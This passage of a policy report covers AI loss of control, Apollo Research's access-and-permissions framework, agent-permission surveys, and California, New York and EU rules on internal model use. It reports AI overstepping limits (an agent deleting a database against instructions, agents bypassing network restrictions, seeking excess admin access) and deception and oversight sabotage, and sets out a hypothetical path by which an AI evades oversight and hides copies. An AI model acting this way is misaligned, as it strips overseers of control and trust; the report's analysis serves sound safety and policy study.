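Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems. For example, researchers lack standard ways to test a model after someone has modified it, safeguards that survive many kinds of modification, and reliable ways to trace modified copies. Developers also report little. Casper and colleagues chose ten language models or model families from the most downloaded releases of 2025. Six came with some account of filtering data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberately modified versions, and no developer mentioned training its model to resist modification. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it.

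Tse and colleagues add that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are, so estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open models than for hosted ones. Researchers also do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

None of the 16 problems is about whether a modified model would act against the person running it. Tse and colleagues come closer to that question, although they leave loss of control off their list of risks. They warn that a model may form a harmful intention in its internal reasoning while its answers remain compliant, and they want developers to disclose whether they monitor all of that reasoning or only the final answer. This is a concern about losing control, though the framework classifies it under transparency.

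### Lost safeguards and lost control

An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers that nobody asked for, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals still does what its user asks. Wang and colleagues separated the two by using a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Before it was trained on wrong advice, 7 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. The training made it broadly misaligned, much as it did the ordinary GPT-4o. The effect therefore involves more than the removal of safeguards, and it is evidence about propensity, one of the factors that loss of control requires.

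These results are still weak evidence that a model would try to escape control, because the tests mostly score written answers, not actions. Their definitions of misalignment also leave out much of what matters for loss of control. Wang and colleagues do not count a wish for more power as misaligned unless it is malicious or illegal. Domingues and colleagues measure eight behaviours, including deception and hostility to humans, but not resistance to shutdown or the gathering of resources. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a single rate provides little information about loss of control. Schreiber and Goldstein did test for power-seeking and self-preservation, but they did so by having models complete sentences, which does not show that the models would carry out a plan.

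The erratic answers that Costa and Vicente observed may be a further reason for doubt, because a model that answers the same question differently each time might struggle to pursue one harmful goal for days. But they detected no loss of general knowledge in the misaligned models, so such a model could still draw on the same knowledge as before.

A less well-known result from Wang and colleagues may be the most relevant. They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more, but did not become broadly misaligned. It could have passed a test built around questions about Nazis or quick money, although deception and sabotage are closer to loss of control than a hateful answer is.

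In a hypothetical case, a software company fine-tunes a model on its old code, some of which is insecure, and uses it as an agent that can change live systems. The tuned model passes the standard tests, but it now works on code all day, the setting where Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment. If it starts to conceal its mistakes, the company can switch it off, provided someone notices. If the company tuned the model through an API, the provider might also notice and could withdraw it, but a company that had downloaded the weights would probably have to catch the problem on its own.

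## Apollo Research's account of tools and permissions

Whether a fine-tuned coding agent could do lasting harm depends largely on what its owner lets it change. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research bases its advice on such decisions. Its *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, November 2025) sorts loss of control into three degrees and recommends limiting where people use AI systems, what the systems can access and what they are permitted to do.

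### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues first examined existing definitions of loss of control and found that they disagree. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers a real incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes that incident because people regained control easily.

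Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the rest included pandemics, a war and large power cuts. Stix and colleagues placed these scenarios on a graph of severity (how many people are affected and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used it to define three degrees of loss of control.

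| Degree | Meaning | Estimated cost | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Above $1.4 billion, short of an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

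The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. They do not count Deviation as loss of control, and the Hugging Face breach would probably fall into that category, based on the disclosed damage. Their "strict" degree is much narrower than the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which also covers cases where people could regain control at extreme cost.

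In the graph, Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and entered the same estimate on both axes. The graph therefore cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a smaller problem that nobody can stop, which limits its use for comparing ways of giving access.

In one of the eight bounded scenarios, an email-writing assistant gradually makes people anxious about communicating. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at $6.3 billion a year, assuming that an additional 1% of American adults develop an anxiety disorder. Nothing in the scenario suggests that the company couldn't switch the assistant off. By the same measure, an agent that had spread across the internet without doing much damage would count as a Deviation, although it might be far harder to stop. Stix and colleagues accept that cost is an imperfect measure and call for research on cases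 where severity and persistence differ.

### Why they avoid capability thresholds

Many AI developers' safety policies rely on capability thresholds, such as the "High" level in OpenAI's. Apollo Research wanted measures that people could adopt despite scientific uncertainty, and Stix and colleagues found too little agreement to build on thresholds:

- Experts disagree about which capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control.
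- They also disagree about what those capabilities consist of, for example whether a system that can survive on its own must be able to copy itself.
- Nobody has established how strong a capability must be before it becomes dangerous. For AI research, Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much AI had already sped up AI progress.

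Several moderate capabilities might also be dangerous together, even if each stays below its own threshold. Stix and colleagues therefore turn to factors that people can see and change today. For example, a company can list the passwords and tools it has given an agent without settling these disputes.

Their approach still depends on some judgement of capability. The questions in their checklist include what a permission would allow a system to do "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system could manipulate its users into granting it more permissions. A company that underestimates its model will answer both questions wrongly.

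### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

**Deployment context** is what people use a system for and the setting in which they use it. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army carries much less risk than one that helps to select targets, although both are in a military setting. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and spread quickly, because the surroundings are complex or people have little time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research, which includes the work of agents inside AI companies. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

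**Affordances** are the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account.

**Permissions** are the actions that people have authorised an AI system to take with its tools. An agent that can reach a social media site but has permission only to read it can't post there, and neither can an agent that has permission to post but no connection to the site.

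Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Their example is an agent that manages a person's email. The user can remove the agent's internet access, because it doesn't need the internet to answer messages. It doesn't need to delete messages either, because archiving them clears the inbox and can be undone. It may need to attach files, but the user can restrict it to one folder or approve each message before it is sent. If the agent can see only free and busy times in the user's calendar, it cannot reveal whom the user is meeting.

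Each restriction makes the system somewhat less convenient to use. Stix and colleagues let the deployer (the person or organisation putting the system to use) decide which risks are acceptable. They recommend repeating the exercise whenever the model or its work changes.

### One model in three systems

An agent gets most of its affordances from its scaffolding, the software around the model. For example, a model that is good at hacking cannot attack anything without a connection. The same model can therefore pose very different risks in different systems, as in this invented comparison.

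| | Customer-service chatbot | Coding agent with cloud credentials | Power-grid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Answers shoppers' questions | Maintains a company's online services | Balances electricity supply and demand |
| Affordances | A chat window and a set of help pages | The internet, the company's code and its cloud account | Grid sensors and switches, but no internet |
| Permissions | Read the help pages and write replies | Run code, rent computers and change live services | Operate switches within fixed limits, without approval |
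| A serious failure | Misleads or manipulates customers | Deletes data, or starts programs that keep running elsewhere | Causes a blackout that spreads to hospitals and water supplies |
| How people could stop it | Take the chatbot offline | Cancel its credentials, then search for anything it set up | Disconnect it and run the grid by hand |

The chatbot has the safest deployment context, affordances and permissions of the three systems, although it can still influence the people it talks to. The grid agent could do the most immediate harm because its deployment context is the most critical. The coding agent might be the hardest to stop because its affordances and permissions let it create things where nobody is looking. Deployment context therefore does most to determine how severe a loss of control would be, while affordances and permissions do more to determine how long it would last.

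Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison in the 2026 safety report. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out model weights, and a customer-service chatbot does not. A coding agent running on a hosted model could not reach its own weights, but it could copy an open model instead, as the closed models did in the self-replication experiments.

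Small changes can move a system from one column towards another. If the grid company gave its agent unrestricted internet access so that it could read weather forecasts, the agent would have some of the coding agent's ways to escape while working in the most critical context.

### What the International AI Safety Report took from Apollo

Bengio and colleagues divide the environment factor into criticality, access and permissions. They took these from Apollo's work and cite the Playbook, published three months earlier, for both the list and their definition of a deployment environment. They kept the term "permissions", renamed "affordances" to "access", and replaced "deployment context" with "criticality", the importance of the systems an AI interacts with.

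Stix and colleagues were themselves influenced by the 2025 edition, using its definition of loss of control as one of their two main reference points, so the similarity between the two works is not independent support for the framework. Neither work tests whether restricting the three factors reduces incidents. Bengio and colleagues also do not recommend the restrictions, and leave governments to decide whether to regulate the access and permissions AI systems receive.

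### The permissions people grant in practice

Bengio and colleagues warn that companies under competitive pressure may cut back on safeguards such as limited permissions. Stix and colleagues expect the same, because an agent that can do more is worth more. Evidence from 2026 shows that people grant agents wide permissions, partly for convenience.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so some of them were still supervising it, but in a different way.

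The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and the company could not tell whether some actions were only simulated. The figures are reassuring about typical use, but loss of control would come from rare cases.

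Human approval, one of the safeguards in the email example, proved weak. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it, and the rate fell to about 5 per cent among those who had answered 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

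Anthropic responded with an automated check that reviewed each action and blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Apollo Research helped test the check with artificial attacks, and after improvements it still missed 7 per cent of them. The check is more reliable than a tired human, but miss rates of 11 and 7 per cent are too high for a power grid.

Surveys of companies suggest that access is often wider than anyone intended:

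- Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70 per cent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49 per cent can audit every action.
- Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) described a survey of 1,000 staff at large American firms, in which agents reached roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved.
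- In Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), 42 per cent of security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended.
- Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) covered a survey in which 31 per cent of organisations let agents work under a human user's identity. Cancelling such an agent's access might also lock out the employee.

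The second and third surveys came from 1Password and Delinea, which sell tools for managing access and benefit from alarming results. Excess access is also older than AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study which found that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed. Spare access often does no harm because most people never use it, but an agent that tries many routes to a goal is more likely to do so.

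### How agents gain more access than anyone intended

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one office agent can read customer records but cannot send messages, while another can email anyone but cannot see the records. Both sets of permissions follow the principle of least privilege. But if the agents share a folder, the first can save a record there and the second can send it to a stranger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across a whole company before its agents start work. Stix and colleagues also tell deployers to consider connected systems, but a company with hundreds of agents may not know which are connected.

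Agents may also choose more access than a task requires. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check blocked it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of ten leading models that found substantial over-privilege. A broad role is often just the easiest way to finish a job, so these findings don't show that the models were seeking power. However, the excess access would still be available if the agent later malfunctioned.

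*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) offers a more optimistic view. Companies could never reset an employee's access for every task, but software can read an agent's instructions and work out which permissions each task needs. The paper argues that this protection should last as agents improve, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is.

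The argument holds for a credential the agent cannot reach. But a capable agent might find another credential, exploit a software flaw or persuade an employee to help. OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions only months after the Playbook came out, so withholding access works only as well as the barriers that enforce it.

### How long the levers would hold

Stix and colleagues expect their three levers to limit the risk only "today and in the near future", without giving a date. They think people will eventually decide that keeping capable systems out of important work means giving up too much. They also think future systems may persuade people to grant more access, or may get round the restrictions on their own.

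Apollo Research calls the result a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, everything it needs to cause loss of control. From then on, misalignment would be enough to trigger it, as would what Apollo calls a pure malfunction, an unforeseen fault in a system whose goals are fine. Since nobody can prove that such faults will never happen, Apollo concludes that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" and that loss of control would very probably follow at some point.

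That conclusion depends on how the odds change over time. If each deployment carried a constant 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, 1,000 independent deployments would bring the total chance to about 63 per cent, and further deployments would push it towards certainty. But if the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and halved every year as safeguards improved, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues show that the risk would not be zero, but they do not show that disaster is likely. In addition, most malfunctions are harmless, even in powerful systems.

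Apollo Research's practical advice does not depend on the stronger conclusion. The group recommends staying out of the state of vulnerability for as long as possible. If people enter it anyway, the group recommends combining testing, monitoring, technical restrictions and emergency plans to keep any trigger from leading to disaster.

### Who controls the levers for open-weight models

Stix and colleagues do not discuss open-weight models. Their framework leaves the final decisions to the deployer, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can deploy it.

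Customers who use a hosted model through an API also choose most of their agents' tools and permissions, so publishing the weights changes less here than one might expect. The main difference is that the provider of a hosted model can see and change more. Anthropic could estimate how many of its customers' agents had safeguards, and with one decision it made automated checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Nobody can sample all the downloaded copies of a model in the same way, or change the settings on all of them.

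Some levers would weaken more than others. Governments could still control the deployment context by setting rules for grid operators or hospitals, which would apply whichever model they used. Outside organisations such as banks and cloud providers would keep some control over affordances because they decide whom to accept as customers. Permissions on a downloader's own computer would depend almost entirely on the downloader and the agent software they chose. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that current agent software offers only limited control over permissions. For example, the program IronClaw has only four broad permissions.

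Users can also restrict an open-weight model more tightly than a hosted one. A hospital, for example, could run a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection, which is impossible with a model that runs on its provider's servers. But nobody can force a careless user to set such limits. Rules for hospitals and grid operators would not cover a hobbyist who gives a downloaded coding agent a credit card and an unrestricted cloud account.

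## Laws that cover internal use in California, New York and the European Union

Governments know which few companies build the strongest models, so these companies are easier to regulate than a hobbyist with a downloaded agent. They use each new model themselves before anyone else can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) warned that policymakers were concentrating on public release and leaving a "serious blind spot" around internal use. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that mention internal use, though they differ in what a company must report and when.

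### Apollo's argument against waiting for release

Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, expected companies to keep their best models private for longer. AI that can do the work of AI researchers may earn a company more inside its own laboratory than as a product, and keeping it private also stops competitors from using it. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and had kept its speech model Voice Engine private for more than a year. Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligent system, may never release its earlier models.

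A rule that starts at release does not apply during this period, when a model may have fewer safeguards and more access than any version customers will get. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request. An internal agent might also be able to change the code that trains its successors or the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what access companies gave their internal systems, and they considered that lack of information part of the problem.

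They gave priority to two scenarios. In the first, loss of control, an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals takes over part of a company's AI research. In the second, a company or a few people inside it use rapidly improving private AI to gain power that nobody outside can see or check, perhaps enough to overthrow a government. The second is a form of misuse because people remain in control of the AI, but it depends on the same secrecy.

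### How AI-run research could escape oversight

Stix and colleagues illustrate the loss-of-control scenario with a system whose task is to improve AI research:

1. The system does well at first, for example by cutting the cost of training to a third.
2. Its developers give it larger projects, more computing power and more autonomy.
3. It runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal, and finds ways round some of them.
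4. Training rewards these successes, so gathering resources and evading oversight become stable habits.
5. It deceives its developers wherever its goals differ from theirs. It might hide copies of itself, alter the monitoring or sabotage safety research.
6. When people find out, millions of copies may be at work across the company and its partners, and regaining control may be extremely difficult.

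Faster progress would make each step harder to catch. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. They then suppose that AI researchers raise this yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold. The company would make a year's progress in six months, because two threefold improvements multiply to ninefold. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but by this measure it only doubles. Reviewers would have half as long to examine each system before a better one replaced it. Outsiders might not notice, because software improvements don't require a new data centre.

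The whole path is hypothetical. Its third and fourth steps assume that the system becomes misaligned, and in 2025 the evidence for scheming was limited to clumsy attempts in controlled tests. The second step is much more plausible because it doesn't require misalignment. People only have to give a useful system more access, as many companies already do with agents. OpenAI's agents have since bypassed network restrictions during internal work, which resembles the third step but falls well short of a long, hidden campaign.

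Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and Europe. In most of them, "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Existing rules might therefore already have covered some internal use, but only under an interpretation that a company could contest in court.

### California's SB 53

California avoided that argument by explicitly naming internal use in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and sets separate duties for internal use.

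The law covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

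- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe how the company handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews the risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders.

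The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the California Public Records Act. The developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model, so the public may learn nothing specific about a model that stays inside the company.

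### Loss of control as a reportable incident

SB 53 counts loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it does not define "loss of control". The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, and the report must state whether internal use was involved. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

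The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control by how hard it is to regain control, while California's reporting rule depends on whether someone is physically harmed. A robot run by a frontier model could qualify under California's rule if it ignored its operator for ten seconds and broke someone's arm. An agent that copied itself across the internet for months without injuring anyone would not, although it would be much closer to what the safety report describes.

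Another provision might cover such an agent. It requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The requirement applies even if no one is injured, but not if the behaviour occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. It is unclear whether the provision would cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, but getting round a network restriction is not necessarily deception.

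The law treats hosted and open-weight releases alike, since both make a model available to third parties. In practice, the duty to report incidents is weaker for open-weight models, because the deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the developer may never learn of one that happens on someone else's computer.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, earlier amendments to the bill would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in an emergency. The enacted law has no such requirement.

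### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's law, including its thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its duties on internal use. It also requires physical harm before loss of control becomes a reportable incident. The main differences are in how the state will supervise companies:

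- Companies report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and a company that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the office's agreement.
- They have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred.
- The office may pass summaries about internal use to other government bodies. California's law provides for sharing incident reports and whistleblowers' reports in this way, but doesn't mention these summaries.
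- The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements.
- A large developer must file a statement with the office identifying its owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state.

The act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it would seem not to cover a model that a company trained and used only in California. This limit could matter for an internal model, but it hardly matters for a public product, which will have users in New York.

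### The EU's definition and its list of access factors

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and developers who don't sign it must show that they comply by other means. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (in a copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks) names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

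The Code's definition of loss of control covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example through misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking or AI systems that build other AI systems on their own. Unlike California's reporting rule, the definition doesn't require an injury. Apollo's Playbook also examined this definition.

The word "modify" in the definition does not make every open-weight release a loss of control. The developer can no longer change the copies, but the definition refers to people in general, and whoever runs a copy can usually still change it.

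The Code asks signatories to consider sources of risk under three headings: capabilities, propensities, and "affordances and other systemic risk sources". The last group includes many of the access conditions that other assessments treat separately:

- the tools, computing power, other AI systems and physical infrastructure a model can reach;
- how the developer releases and distributes the model;
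- how much human oversight there is;
- how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards or steal its weights;
- how many businesses and people use it.

This list makes the Code more specific about access than either state law. A developer following it would have to consider an agent's tools and the publication of its weights in the same assessment of loss of control. The International AI Safety Reports do not consider the two together. But the Code does not specify how much each factor should count, so two developers could use the same list and reach opposite conclusions about a release.

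### Open-weight models under the Code

According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Act exempts some free and open-source models from certain duties, but not those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

For such a model, the Code requires safeguards that suit how the developer releases it and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The experiments on modified models showed that no safeguard for open weights reliably meets that standard. One measure the Code suggests is staging access, for instance by not publishing the weights at first. The Code also says that a developer who finds the risk unacceptable should restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. For open weights, only a restriction before publication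 would be fully effective.

The Code's security rules also depend on what other developers have published. A signatory must protect a model's weights until it publishes or deletes them, unless the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. For example, a company whose closed model ranks just below the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro would have no duty under this part of the Code to protect that model's weights.

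This exemption makes sense for misuse, because a thief could download the more capable open model instead, but it makes less sense for loss of control. The Code's security measures are also meant to stop a model from copying out its own weights, and a misaligned model that escaped could cause harm even if a more capable, better-behaved one were already public. The exemption compares only capabilities, although loss of control also depends on a model's propensities. It also covers more capable closed models each time someone publishes a more capable open one.

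### Whether EU law covers purely internal models

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that never leave the company. Pistillo also co-wrote Apollo's report, so the two sources are not independent, but the chapter gives arguments on both sides.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use starts with the Act's scope. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, and it defines putting into service to include a company's own use of a system in the Union. It also applies when people in the Union use a system's output, even if the company runs the system elsewhere.

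Two exceptions could leave some internal use outside the law. One covers AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and the other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A company could argue that a model used only to build the next model falls under both. The argument would be weaker if the same model also wrote code for products or helped the legal department, because research would no longer be its sole purpose. The exceptions are therefore most likely to apply to AI-run research, the internal use that worried Apollo most.

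The Code's wording suggests that internal use is covered. It defines "use" to include use by the developer itself, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, and counts AI models among possible insider threats. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act it is meant to implement. The Code's main reporting duty also depends on release, because a developer must give the European AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it places a model on the market. That report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or supervise other models, so the Office would learn about the period of purely internal use only after it had ended. If the developer never released the model, this duty might never arise.

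### The three sets of rules compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, under a binding law |
| **Training threshold** | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| **Size of company** | Most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Most duties start at $500 million in revenue | No minimum, but small firms may report less |
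| **Routine reports** | Internal-use summary every three months, or as the developer reasonably chooses | Internal-use summary every three months, or as the office agrees | Model Report at market release; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
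| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| **Public disclosure** | Framework and release reports, but not internal-use summaries | Framework and release reports, but not internal-use summaries | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

The EU deadlines cover more kinds of incident. The AI Office must receive a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. If the Code covers the internal models involved, a breach like the one at Hugging Face would fit this description much more easily than it would fit California's rule on loss of control.

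The lower EU threshold may soon cover too many companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the European Commission to update the threshold so that the duties keep applying only to the most advanced models.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) compared the three sets of rules in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected defenders. Anthropic used an early version internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on April 7.

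Six weeks is shorter than the usual interval between reports to California. If summaries were due every 91 days and a company's launch plans were unrelated to that schedule, a six-week period of internal use would fall entirely between two due dates about 54 per cent of the time. In those cases, the state would learn about the model only after its announcement. SB 53 provides for written updates "as appropriate", but does not explicitly require one for a new model.

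Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that a company write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the company would argue that the model is safe to use and examine the means, motive and opportunity for two threats, misbehaviour by the AI and misuse by insiders. For AI misbehaviour, these three factors correspond closely to capability, propensity and environment in the International AI Safety Report's account of loss of control.

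| | What a company would report about its own AI |
|---|---|
| **Means** | Results on difficult research and programming tasks, and tests of whether the model can reason covertly |
| **Motive** | Tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and records of actual misbehaviour |
| **Opportunity** | What the model does inside the company, its permissions, and how well monitoring works |

Reports like these would give a regulator the facts about access that current law leaves largely to the company. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to describe its safety plan and follow it, but set no minimum standard for the plan, so a company could comply by following a weak one.

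### Objections about cost, secrecy and self-reporting

The objection about cost influenced New York's law. Hochul complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an article by the American law firm DWT. The amendments brought the act into line with California's. The federal government has objected to state AI laws more generally. An executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

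Compliance costs should be modest. The main duties apply only to very large businesses, which can use the same evidence for several regulators, and California and New York both accept existing model documentation if it contains the required information. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* notes that California chose to require disclosure rather than limit what models can do, which leaves companies free to keep developing them. Delaney and colleagues offer their report format partly to help companies meet all three sets of rules at once. The better argument against state laws is that complying with 50 different versions would be costly, but that concern is less urgent because New York copied California.

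Secrecy is harder to defend. The public can read a company's general framework but not its summaries about internal use. California will publish anonymised reports on incidents from 2027 and New York from 2028, but neither law requires the state to publish anything about the routine assessments. Citizens would have to trust officials to notice a problem and act on it. That offers little reassurance in Apollo's second scenario, where a company becomes powerful enough to influence a government.

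Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help anyone planning to get past them. Delaney and colleagues suggest putting information about insider threats in a confidential annex and publishing a summary of the risks from the AI itself. The public would then learn more about loss of control without seeing details that could help someone steal the weights.

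The most serious objection is that companies assess themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders without access to the internal models can confirm little in a report beyond what the developer chooses to reveal. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but does not directly require it to hire any. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

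California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. In 2026, four companies gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, but this was voluntary, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

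### Enforcement up to December 2026

In California, only the attorney general can sue under SB 53's rules for developers, for up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company counts as large. New York cannot enforce its act until January 2027, when it will allow the same amount for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging inadequate safeguards.

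A lawsuit or a fine comes after the event, and neither state law explicitly lets the office that receives the reports make a company stop using a model internally. The Code's text goes further because signatories promise not to continue developing or using a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves, using criteria they have written.

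## METR's assessment of agents inside four AI companies

California, New York and the EU leave companies to judge most of the risks of their own internal AI. In early 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, examined the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is about "rogue deployments", meaning sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible, but that agents could not have made them hard to shut down.

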